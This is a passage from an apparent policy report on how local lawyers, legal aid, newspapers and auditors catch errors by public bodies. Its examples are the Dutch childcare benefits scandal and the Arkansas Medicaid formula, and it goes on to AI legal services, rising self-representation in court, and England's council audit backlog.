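By November 2021 about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, according to DutchNews.nl. The government has since recognized roughly 40,000 parents as victims. More than 1,100 children of affected parents went into care between 2015 and 2020, according to national statistics reported in DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021). Debt could have contributed to this, but so could problems the families already had, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

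Even the number of victims is now in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 people had received compensation without having been victims. If so, perhaps half the official total is wrong. Hart van Nederland reported in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the mistaken payments, and that the errors delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back. No parent's lawyer had a reason to challenge these payments, and the error became public because insiders talked to a national newspaper.

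Many parents are still waiting for additional compensation in late 2026. The government has nearly finished its basic assessments, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). But a foundation that handles many of the larger claims completes only about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). At the current rate, it would complete about 4,500 claims between October 2026 and the deadline, instead of about 10,000. Moinat cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes up a claim, in a set of questions to the government titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

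In Universiteit Leiden's *Dutch childcare benefits scandal* (2025), the law professor Ymre Schuurmans attributes the delays mainly to complicated rules about who is entitled to what. According to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026), the Dutch government proposed a law in October 2026 to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support.

The courts are still extending the state's responsibility. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). But for now the government is not carrying out a promised review of all cases in which children were removed from their homes (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026).

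The state now also pays for lawyers to help parents through the process. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits agency, lets parents choose their own lawyer, so a parent in Helmond can use someone nearby who already knows the case.

### The two cases compared

| | Arkansas | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who first saw the pattern | Clients and De Liban, within months of the change | González Pérez, through the families at Dadim |
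| What closeness contributed | An existing relationship with Ledgerwood, and detailed evidence of life with fewer hours | Access to both the agency and its clients, and probably trust |
| What outsiders contributed | Fries's recalculation, court orders and pressure from legislators | Rulings, internal records, publicity and money for compensation |
| How long correction took | 10 months for better notices, 28 for the ruling against the formula and over seven years for the appeals process | About five years for the end of all or nothing, and at least 13 for compensation |
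| What would probably have happened without the lawyer | The coding errors would have lasted longer, perhaps until the state changed systems | The rule would have hurt more families before it ended |

The last row is a guess. Arkansas replaced its software after three years, which would have removed the coding errors even if nobody had found them, but the people affected would have gone without care in the meantime. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule hurt parents across the country, so another lawyer, or Palmen, might eventually have forced the issue. Palmen wrote her memo days after the Council of State ruled against the authority in a Dadim case, so even this internal warning depended partly on someone's appeal.

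Not all of this work required physical closeness. De Liban's own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, describes workshops across Arkansas, as well as webinars and live video for people who lived in remote areas or couldn't travel. He and his clients made films about their lives that at least 30,000 people saw. A national hotline could probably have collected the same complaints if people had known about it and trusted it. In both cases, though, the first clients reached a lawyer through existing local connections.

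### Indispensable lawyers or indispensable institutions

The argument for local lawyers is that the agencies did not find these faults themselves. De Liban told Axios for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that Arkansas had not projected how large its cuts would be. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to the missing care, though others thought the state should compensate them.

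But the lawyers could not end the harm alone. Legal Aid's 18 warnings changed little until a federal appeals court backed it. González Pérez could win occasional cases, but while the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule, the authority could keep applying it to everyone else. Only national institutions could change the rule, examine the risk model or pay thousands of families.

National bodies may not have needed local lawyers to find the problem, and in Arkansas they probably didn't. If the cerebral palsy error affected 300 of about 8,000 people, an auditor who picked 100 people at random and recalculated their hours by hand would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 300. That would have taken far less work than the lawsuit. Local lawyers were indispensable there largely because nobody had carried out a basic audit.

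The same audit would have missed the main problem in the Netherlands. An inspector who checked whether officials applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly would often have found that they did, and the highest court agreed with the rule. To see the problem, someone had to ask what a debt of €9,000 did to a family that had not documented €500. A distant body can ask that too, as the Ombudsman did, but only after it has heard from such families.

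### Scandals that left no record

These two cases are famous because the lawyers succeeded, so they are a biased sample. If another state had made the same coding error but had no lawyer with hundreds of hours to spend on it, there might be no lawsuit, no testimony and no news story. Its records would show only that people were receiving fewer hours of care. The known cases are therefore not good evidence that local lawyers usually catch such errors.

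The other well-documented American cases also come from places with determined lawyers. Idaho called its formula for disability services a trade secret until the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued. The court found the formula unconstitutionally arbitrary. Eppink (2023), who represented the families, told the US Senate that they were still litigating a decade after filing suit. In Oregon, Disability Rights Oregon discovered that the state had programmed a 30% cut in hours into its assessment tool. Richardson and colleagues report that Oregon quickly agreed to restore the hours, partly because of the Idaho ruling. A local victory can help people in places whose lawyers could not have afforded to win the first case.

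The sample also leaves out cases that would make agencies look better. An agency that notices a faulty update and fixes it within a week rarely makes the news. Idaho's lawyers themselves found that the automated system sometimes increased benefits or overcame human bias.

Dutch records could support a fairer test. The fraud team also investigated childcare agencies other than Dadim, and some agencies' clients could presumably find a lawyer more easily than others. Researchers could compare how many families at each agency objected, how many won and how soon they got their money back. They would have to account for possible differences between agencies in how strong the families' cases were.

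### What carries over to current AI

Both systems were much simpler than current AI. The Arkansas formula was a fixed flowchart, and its designer could work through it on paper during a break in a trial. A lawyer challenging a decision made with a large AI model could instead ask the agency to rerun the model with one fact changed, such as whether the client had diabetes, and compare the results. The agency would need to have kept the exact version of the model and the instructions it used, because the vendor may have updated the model since.

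The Dutch risk model is a closer precedent because it was trained on past cases, and officials received scores that marked cases as suspicious without giving a reason. Some laws now give people a right to an explanation, and some models can write one. But a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the score, so someone still has to check it against the facts of the case.

Other lessons apply to any kind of software. The vendor in Arkansas used the wrong version of a published formula, and a vendor could make the same mistake with an AI model. An agency can also assign too few hours to a group, or penalize a missing receipt too harshly, however accurate the model is. Clients would experience these mistakes in much the same way, as a sudden change that does not match anything in their lives.

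AI may also make patterns easier to find. Much of a lawyer's work in such cases is comparing assessments, and AI tools can help legal-aid offices read hundreds of them. An agency could use similar tools to audit its own decisions every night. Neither would help if the agency refused to release its records or if the people affected never contacted anyone.

States are giving AI more of this work. Axios reports that some are using it for time-consuming tasks as they prepare Medicaid and food assistance for stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. More frequent checks make it more likely that a small discrepancy in reported income will end someone's benefits, and legal-aid offices may not grow enough to handle the extra cases.

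De Liban now leads TechTonic Justice, a national organization that fights harmful uses of AI in public services. In May 2026 it joined local and national groups in a lawsuit over an interRAI assessment that Nebraska uses for people with developmental disabilities (Legal Aid of Nebraska, *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state*, 2026). The expertise he built up working with Arkansas clients is now available in other states, but the Nebraska case still began with a local client, Nicholas Bessey, and a legal-aid office in his state.

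## AI legal services where lawyers are scarce

The families who lost benefits in Arkansas and the Netherlands found lawyers nearby, but they would have struggled to in much of the United States. About 41% of American counties are legal deserts, with few or no practicing lawyers for their population. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, attributes the estimate to the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for free legal help. The case for AI legal services should be strongest in these counties, because they have more unmet need and fewer lawyers to displace. But the remaining law offices are often small, and a modest loss of income could close one.

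### Counties with few lawyers

An area is usually called a legal desert if it has fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. In 2020 the American Bar Association found that 1,272 of 3,141 US counties fell below that threshold, according to the University of Northern Iowa's *Access to Justice United States*. Legal Examiner's *Lack of lawyers in rural areas leaves too many without representation* reports that 54 counties had no lawyer and 182 had only one or two.

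Counts of lawyers per resident can mislead. Legal Examiner calls Gregory County, South Dakota, a legal desert, but its 11 lawyers for 4,200 residents come to 2.6 per 1,000. Elsewhere, counts may overstate the supply. Peters, Bartling and Meyer (2024), in *Understanding Rural Legal Deserts to Inform Public Policy*, point out that bar lists include retired lawyers and those who work for governments or companies, whom residents cannot hire. They estimated the demand for lawyers in each of 2,307 counties outside metropolitan areas and subtracted the number employed in private law offices. By that measure, more than half of the counties had a shortage.

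The United States has plenty of lawyers overall, and their number rose to 1.37 million in 2025, according to Practice Source's *ABA Report*. But many rural lawyers are close to retirement. Coosa County, Alabama, has three lawyers for about 10,000 people, and WBHM reports that only one will be under 70 in 2030. Replacements are hard to attract. Boleman (2025), in *Much-anticipated report issued on legal deserts, drop in lawyers*, lists law school debt and aging among the causes of lawyer shortages in 58 Virginia localities. A graduate with large loan payments needs an income that a small office may not provide.

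Some places also have too few paying clients. The only active lawyer in Bland County, Virginia, which has about 6,000 residents, also teaches at Virginia Tech, so she presumably does not depend on local clients for her living. Free legal help is even scarcer. Law360's *Gap In Access To Legal Assistance Remains Wide, ABA Finds* reports 2.8 paid legal-aid lawyers per 10,000 poor people in the United States, and one per 10,000 in Mississippi. The median starting salary for legal-aid lawyers was $57,500 in 2022, while all lawyers averaged $163,770, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Help for Civil Matters Shouldn’t Be Reserved for the Rich*.

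Peters and colleagues found that lawyers in legal deserts earn about as much as other rural lawyers, and concluded that financial incentives may do less than policymakers hope. The finding is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the income of lawyers already there doesn't show what a newcomer would earn. If a county can support only one lawyer, the second one leaves and the one who stays earns a normal living.

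AI could enlarge legal deserts, but it did not create them. They mostly formed before people could use a chatbot to draft a will.

### How a small practice pays for itself

A lawyer in a small town often has to take many kinds of work. Wills, leases and property transfers are fairly predictable, and the client usually knows the price in advance. Courts also appoint lawyers for people who cannot afford one, at a rate the state or county sets. A dispute over a refused benefit or insurance claim can take the lawyer many hours, and the client may have little money.

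The following budget is for a hypothetical office with 160 routine matters a year at $750 each and 30 disputes at $400 each.

| Illustrative yearly budget | Hours | Amount | Fees per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills, leases and property transfers | 800 | $120,000 | $150 |
| Court appointments | 400 | $36,000 | $90 |
| Disputes with agencies, banks and insurers | 300 | $12,000 | $40 |
| All fees | 1,500 | $168,000 | $112 |
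| Rent, assistant, insurance and other costs | | −$78,000 | |
| Left for the lawyer | | $90,000 | |

The office costs $52 for every hour the lawyer works, so disputes that bring in $40 an hour could not support it by themselves. She depends on routine work to keep the office open. If she has hours to spare, the disputes are still worth taking, because she owes the rent either way.

Suppose she would retire or move away if she made less than $70,000. She can afford to lose $20,000 in fees, or one-sixth of her routine work. If clients take more than that to an AI service, her office closes, and the county also loses her work on court appointments and disputes, which no AI service has taken over.

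AI could also keep her in business. If it cut the office's costs by $20,000, she could lose a third of her routine work and still make $70,000. If it halved the time a dispute takes, she could handle 60 a year instead of 30 and earn another $12,000, provided 30 more people could pay $400 each. But AI can't supply more clients. If one resident in 30 pays for routine work each year, her 160 matters require 4,800 residents, so a county the size of Bland could support only one such office.

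There is little evidence that rural lawyers rely on fees from wills and leases to support their work against agencies or insurers, and no rural office seems to have published an account of how much it relies on them. Legal Examiner describes one of three private lawyers in Burke, South Dakota, a town of 650 people. She is also the town's attorney. Her practice combines different kinds of work, but her steady income may come from the town contract, which an AI will-writing service would not threaten. Well-paid court appointments could provide steady income for lawyers elsewhere.

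The cross-subsidy also matters less where a nonprofit handles the disputes, as Legal Aid of Arkansas did. But the groups that Legal Services Corporation funds generally serve people with incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty level, according to its *Justice Where We Live* (2025). In 2025 that was about $19,600 for someone living alone. A home health aide who makes $25,000 and loses a benefit would usually have to find a private lawyer, so clients like her depend on that lawyer's office staying open.

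Households are still paying for legal work. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that household spending on legal services in 2025, adjusted for prices, was 12.1% above its pre-2020 trend. They work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but the spending figures come from the government. The increase began in 2021, so AI did not start it. Spending on wills and leases in small counties could easily have fallen without showing up in the national total.

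### Who supplies AI legal services

Someone who wants legal help from AI can ask a general chatbot or hire a firm that uses AI under a license, and the differences between the two matter most when something goes wrong.

| | General chatbots | Garfield.Law (England) | New types of firm (Arizona and Utah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Mostly the user, who has to answer to the court for any filing | The firm and its named solicitors | The licensed company and any lawyers it employs |
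| Where the lawyers are | There are none | In England, but not necessarily near the client | Often elsewhere in the state or country |
| Matters | Almost anything | Unpaid debts of up to £10,000 | Depends on the firm; examples include injury claims and criminal records |
| Opposing an agency, bank or insurer | Helps write against anyone but represents nobody | Only if it owes the client a debt | Insurers in injury claims; rarely small benefit cases |

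General chatbots handle the widest range of cases because their makers don't take users on as clients. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that a chatbot is the only help available to many people who represent themselves. Regulators can still penalize a company that advertises its software as a lawyer. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had called its product "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

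England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law in 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses collect unpaid bills through the small claims court, beginning with a reminder letter that cost £2 at launch. The client approves each step. The system does not suggest case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high.

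Before AI legal services, a plumber owed £600 might well have given up, since a solicitor could cost more than the debt. A service that helps him claim gives him legal help he would not have had and takes no client from a local lawyer, but it does not help a customer who thinks the bill is wrong. LexisNexis (2026) estimates that 23.4% of people in England and Wales live in areas with high need for legal aid and limited access to it. If AI makes it cheaper to bring claims in those areas, more of these people could face a claim with nobody to advise them.

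Most US states allow only lawyers to own law firms. Arizona abolished this rule in 2021 and has since licensed well over 100 businesses with outside owners, including LegalZoom and the accounting firm KPMG. Each must appoint a lawyer responsible for its compliance. Utah opened a supervised program in 2020 that can also allow nonlawyers and software to provide some legal services, though it later made the program harder to enter. One company there, Rasa Legal, uses software to identify people who qualify to have a criminal record cleared, then helps them apply.

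Outside investors can pay for technology that a solo lawyer couldn't afford. But they also want a return, and that affects which opponents a firm will take on. A firm that keeps a third of a $90,000 injury settlement has good reason to fight an insurer. It has much less reason to spend 20 hours getting an agency to restore a few hours of home care a week, unless a law makes the agency pay the firm's fees or AI does nearly all the work.

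### Legal-aid lawyers with AI

Legal-aid offices don't need to make a profit from each case, so AI could lead them to take on more disputes of this kind. Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers, reports in its *Access to Justice AI landscape* that 74% of legal-aid professionals in a 2025 survey used AI, compared with 37% of legal professionals in another of its surveys. Only 40% of the legal-aid professionals who used AI did so every week.

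The earliest field study, from 2024, is already out of date, given how much AI has improved since. In it, Chien and Kim gave legal-aid workers one to two months of access to paid AI tools and offered a random subset extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, according to Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*. About 90% of participants said they had become more productive. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that 88% of those with extra support described positive effects, compared with 62% of the others.

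Everyone in the study had AI tools, so the comparison measures the value of the support, not of the tools. The results are also workers' own impressions and do not show whether more clients kept their homes or benefits.

Later trials measured performance directly, though not with legal-aid lawyers. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. AI raised productivity by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with a tool that looked up legal sources contained invented material about as often as work done without AI, while a reasoning model without that feature added new errors. The reasoning model, o1-preview, dates from 2024 and is older than the trial.

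AI can also help the officials on the other side of a benefits case. A caseworker who gets the rules right at the start could prevent a wrong refusal, so the client would not need a lawyer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who guide people through programs such as Medicaid. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. But use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

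The Legal Services Corporation found that poor rural households got no help, or not enough, with 94% of their legal problems. Suppose AI let legal-aid offices handle 2.4 times as many problems equally well, the top of the range in the student trial. If the share of problems that got enough help rose in proportion, it would go from 6% to about 14%. That would be a large improvement, but about 86% of problems would still get no help or not enough.

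Offices also have practical reasons to adopt AI slowly. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) mentioned cost, office rules, confidentiality and the poor quality of some tools. Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas decided to run AI on its own computers, partly to protect clients' privacy. The most useful application may be as modest as taking new clients' details. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing an AI voice agent that does this at any hour, so that its 200 lawyers could spend more time in court.

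### When people represent themselves

Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of who goes to court without a lawyer. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up, and chooses the option with the best expected result. Suppose a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and puts in work worth $1,200. Filing alone is better than giving up if the claim is worth more than $4,000 (0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200). Hiring a lawyer is best if the claim is worth more than $6,000, because the extra 30 percentage points in the chance of winning are then worth more than the extra $1,800.

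If AI halves the cost of the work to $600, the range of claims that people file without a lawyer widens to between $2,000 and $8,000. People with claims worth $2,000 to $4,000 can now go to court instead of giving up, which supports the hopeful case. Those with claims worth $6,000 to $8,000 stop hiring lawyers, which supports the concern about local practices. In a county with no lawyer to hire, only the first effect can happen.

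Many more people now file in federal court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, excluded prisoners and mass litigation and counted 41,490 cases with a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022. The share of cases with a self-represented party rose from about 11% to 16.8%. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that most of the additional self-represented people would otherwise have given up rather than hired a lawyer, although new clients could have replaced some who chose to represent themselves.

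AI's role in the increase is less certain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes rising household debt as another cause, since people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford lawyers. But nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the share also never rose above 12.1% between 2005 and 2022, even during the Great Recession.

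The Georgetown article's political explanation is harder to rule out. Federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves, and filings rose most that year. But the share had already reached 14.5% in 2024. Another objection in the article is that the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI writing may be unreliable. The software flagged 18% of complaints in early 2026 but only one of 800 from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

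For someone disputing an automated decision, the type of case matters more than the total. Shah and Levy found the increase in categories such as civil rights and consumer credit, where people mostly start new disputes. They found almost no increase in the group of categories that includes most requests to review an agency's or insurer's decision. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of people without a lawyer in Social Security benefit appeals fell from 6.4% to 4.0%.

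The reason may be that Social Security lawyers usually take a capped share of the overdue benefits if they win, so clients need no money in advance. People who can get a lawyer on those terms apparently still want one. This is encouraging for local lawyers, but only in programs that pay enough in overdue benefits to cover a fee.

### Results, invented cases and the load on courts

People who represent themselves are filing more cases, but their chance of winning has not improved. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within six months. Before AI, judges dismissed about 60% of them and 20% settled. Afterwards, judges dismissed 63% and 23% settled, while outright wins stayed below 1%. Because the number of cases doubled, settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter.

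In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI writing with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. This does not prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to need AI to write them up, and some of the other complaints may have involved AI without showing obvious signs of it.

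The new plaintiffs were not mainly the poorest, either. The share who received a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a Google manager who approached about 80 lawyers and organizations before using AI to sue four universities for rejecting his son. He has won several procedural rulings. In another case, a defense lawyer said that a woman who used AI had a viable claim, but the court threw it out after she filed several very long versions.

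Invented citations are especially dangerous for people who can't check them. *From Process to Evidence* cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents, including mistakes by lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports 52 court rulings on improper use of AI in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. Judges have also become more alert to such misuse, so the error rate per filing may not have risen nearly as fast. Nobody keeps a similar count of cases that people won with AI's help.

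All this adds to the courts' work. By mid-2025, filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases had risen by 158% per court. Part of the rise came from more entries per case, which also increased where both sides had lawyers. Cases were not taking longer to finish, so judges were either working faster or giving each document less attention.

Evidence about AI's effect is weaker for state and local courts, which handle over 90% of civil cases. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because filing is cheaper and easier. But Zhang and colleagues found no increase in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. AI's help with writing may change little in these courts if writing was never the obstacle.

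### Debt judgments that nobody contests

Only 6% of people sued over a debt in Los Angeles reply. When they don't, the court can rule for the company without hearing from them, which is called a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 188 such judgments that trained law students reexamined. In 4% of them, the court should have refused the company's request entirely, for example because the company had sued too late. A different error, which should have reduced the amount owed, appeared in 10%.

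This is unusually direct evidence of what happens when hardly anyone challenges a claim. The sample is small, so the share of judgments that the court should have refused could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. But the court handles up to 30,000 requests a year, and at that volume a 4% share would mean about 1,200 people owing money under wrongly granted judgments. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each case, and Worledge and colleagues warn that AI may help debt buyers file more lawsuits.

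One AI assistant checks each legal requirement and points to the relevant passage in the file. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, reviewers who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. A court could use such a tool to correct errors for people who have no lawyer and have never heard of the tool. That may help a rural debtor more than a chatbot she would have to find herself.

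However, the assistant can only check what is in the file. If a woman paid the debt years ago and has the receipt at home, the company's papers may still appear to be in order.

### What AI can do without someone present

In legal work, current AI is best at drafting documents such as appeal letters and complaints. It is less reliable on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of complex legal tasks. A lawyer who reviews the AI's work can fix a small mistake that would lose the case for a client working alone.

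Gathering evidence starts with knowing which facts matter. In an experiment in China for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about real cases and described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a chatbot that asks good questions could close some of it. The chatbot could not visit an apartment to measure the mold, or persuade a nervous neighbor to sign a statement. A client may be able to do both herself if the AI tells her what to look for, unless she is too ill or the neighbor won't speak to her.

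AI can prepare someone for likely questions at a hearing, but it generally cannot speak for her there. In 2025, judges of a New York appeals court stopped a man who tried to present his argument through an AI-generated avatar. But a lawyer in a distant city can often appear by video if the client's internet connection is good enough.

Centralizing hearings could also give people more local help in disputing an eviction. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rural Law Practice in the News* (2026) describes a new court in Elmira, New York, that handles eviction cases from the small town and village courts of Chemung County. Tenants may have to travel farther, but the court system expects a legal-aid group to be able to represent every eligible tenant there, because its lawyers no longer have to cover many courtrooms.

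A legal-aid office can use AI to look for patterns across its clients' cases, but people who represent themselves with a chatbot have no such office. If 300 users in one state ask about the same strange cut in their benefits, each gets a separate answer. The company that runs the chatbot might be able to find the pattern in its records, but it has no duty to look, and its privacy promises may prevent it from telling a lawyer who could act on it.

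## Local newspapers and council auditors as checks on public bodies

Newspapers and auditors look for patterns of error in a public body's work whether or not anyone has complained. In the United States many local papers have closed, and in England the yearly audit of council accounts nearly stopped. AI didn't cause either loss, but in both cases the checking weakened while the public bodies kept operating. Both are therefore relevant to the last step in the argument about local checks, which is whether more errors go uncorrected when fewer people look for them.

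### What a town pays when its newspaper closes

American towns and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders charge more if they fear that officials will waste the money. In *Financing dies in darkness*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed, or about $650,000 for each bond issue.

If a town borrows $65 million and repays it in one sum after ten years, an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest costs $65,000 a year, which might pay for one reporter. But the town could not easily lower its rate by hiring the reporter itself, since lenders would have little reason to trust coverage that officials paid for.

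Newspapers often close in places that are already in trouble, where lenders would charge more anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore also looked at neighboring areas. Those that still had robust news coverage saw no rise in borrowing costs, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. Neighbors share much of their economy, so a regional slump should have affected both. The comparison does less to rule out a purely local shock, such as a factory closure that ruins one town's newspaper and tax base together.

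The details fit the idea that officials behaved worse once nobody was watching. In the 2018 version of the study, Gao and colleagues found a larger effect for revenue bonds, which towns repay from a particular project's income and which are easier to misuse. Closures also went with higher government wages, larger deficits and more use of expensive ways to borrow, such as negotiated sales. In these, a government agrees terms with a chosen bank instead of inviting competing bids, a choice a reporter might well question.

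Lenders might also charge more because they know less, even if officials behave as before. The higher wages and deficits suggest that behavior did change, though higher wages can also mean better staff. The distinction matters for AI because software that reads a town's accounts could give a lender in New York most of the information it wants, but it would not expose the mayor to criticism from voters.

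Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* (2018), which predates current AI, reports that newspapers mattered most in states with poor governance and that online media had not adequately replaced them.

Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for local journalism, puts the national cost at $1.1 billion. It applied an average effect of 0.086 percentage points to government borrowing in each state, according to the share of people who live in areas short of local news. This extends the original study's estimate to new places without retesting it. That study measured what happens after a closure, but some of these areas may have lost their paper long ago or never had one.

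Interest rates also reflect only what worries lenders. A county that wrongly refuses 50 people a benefit may even look like a slightly safer borrower, because it spends less. The study is good evidence that scrutiny has measurable value, but it provides little evidence of how many such refusals a newspaper would have exposed.

### England abolishes its auditor

England had public auditors for local bodies from 1844. *What is happening to Local Public Audit in England* (Murphy and Lakoma, 2025) describes how the Audit Commission, created in 1983, took over the district auditors. Its own staff then did 70% of the audits and private firms did the rest.

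In 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which it called costly and bureaucratic. It expected to save £50 million a year, and later raised the estimate to £1 billion over ten years. Private firms have done all the council audits since 2012/13, and the Commission closed in 2015. Councils could choose their own auditors, but nearly all let one body, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), choose for them.

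Little seemed to change at first, and auditors finished 97% of the 2014/15 audits on time. That share fell to 57% for 2018/19 and 1% for 2022/23. Auditors had given only five of the 467 opinions due by September 30, 2023 (PSAA, 2023). Another 456 were still missing from earlier years, which brought the backlog to 918. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, gives this as the peak in *Local Audit Backlog Rebuilding Assurance*.

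Late audits meant that councils had to plan the next year's budget without knowing whether the last year's figures were right. According to the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021), the ministry responsible for councils also used to treat a late audit as a hint that something was wrong at that council, but this warning sign became useless once most audits were late.

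The cost of this is hard to estimate. English councils can borrow from central government at standard rates, so a council without audited accounts does not necessarily pay more interest, as an American town might. This protects taxpayers from higher borrowing costs, but it also means that a missing audit may not show up in the rate a council pays.

### Too few firms, or too little money

According to *Administrative Paralysis*, by Brackley, Jose and colleagues, three firms (Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton and Mazars) audited almost 90% of English councils until 2023. They dominated the market throughout the five years in which audit timeliness collapsed, so this concentration can't explain the collapse by itself. Nor was one bad firm responsible, since even the best of the five main firms in 2019/20 finished only 54% of its audits on time, and the worst finished 37%.

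Brackley and colleagues compared England with Scotland and Wales, which kept public audit bodies:

| Council audits | England | Scotland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does them | Private firms | A public body and private firms, in rotation | A public body alone since 2020/21 |
| 2022/23 audits finished on time | 1% | 19% | 50% |
| 2022/23 audits unfinished by June 30, 2024 | 68% | 13% | 14% |
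| Average delay, 2021/22 | 296 days | 45 days | 99 days |
| Rise in average cost, 2011/12 to 2023/24 | 35% | about 12% | about 17% |

Wales has a single auditor and did far better than England at completing audits on time, so having few auditors does not in itself cause late audits. The Welsh auditor's main job was auditing public bodies, and it could not leave for better-paid work. Wales also has only 22 councils, which makes the audits easier to organize but means that one or two late ones can change its percentages a lot.

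Auditors throughout Britain had to cope with the pandemic and with accounting standards that require difficult valuations of property and pensions. These pressures caused delays, and even Scotland finished only 19% of its audits on time, but they do not explain why England's delays were so much longer. England's problems also began before the pandemic.

Money seems to have mattered more. David Heald, an emeritus professor at the University of Glasgow, said in Public Finance's *Quality assurance how did local audit performance sink so far* (2025) that the policy mistake was to cut fees for council audits just as fees for private audits were rising. Staff could earn more for less stressful work elsewhere, and the National Audit Office heard that both audit firms and councils were losing qualified people. The firms that were losing staff also had more to do on each council audit, because the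 FRC demanded more thorough work after the construction company Carillion collapsed.

The standard audit fee then rose by an average of 238% in 2023/24, so a council that had paid £100,000 would now pay £338,000. In an example from PSAA, 84% of the increase was the price needed to attract enough firms. The increase partly reversed an earlier fall. If the average cost in 2023/24 was 35% above its 2011/12 level after the 238% rise, it must have fallen by roughly 60% beforehand. Brackley and colleagues, however, see the increase as a reward for failure.

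Still, an independent review in 2020 had found that fees were at least 25% too low. Closing a 25% gap would have required raising them by a third. Some of the remaining increase presumably reflects greater risk and extra work since then, and some reflects PSAA's lack of other suppliers. The concentration of audit work in a handful of firms did harm because England had no public auditor to step in when those firms fell behind, and PSAA had to pay what they would accept when it needed new contracts.

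Grant Thornton (2025), which had the largest share of the audit work in 2019/20, told Parliament that the appointing bodies were to blame for setting fees too low and giving the work to too few firms. The firm benefits from higher fees, so it has a reason to say they were too low, but it has little reason to complain that too few firms were given the work.

Contracts made the problem worse. The National Audit Office reported that PSAA did not believe it could require an auditor to finish by a given date. Under later terms, a firm collects its whole fee once it has done 75% of the work. At least six organizations shared responsibility for the system, so no single one had the job of noticing that it was failing.

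### Clearing the backlog without checking the accounts

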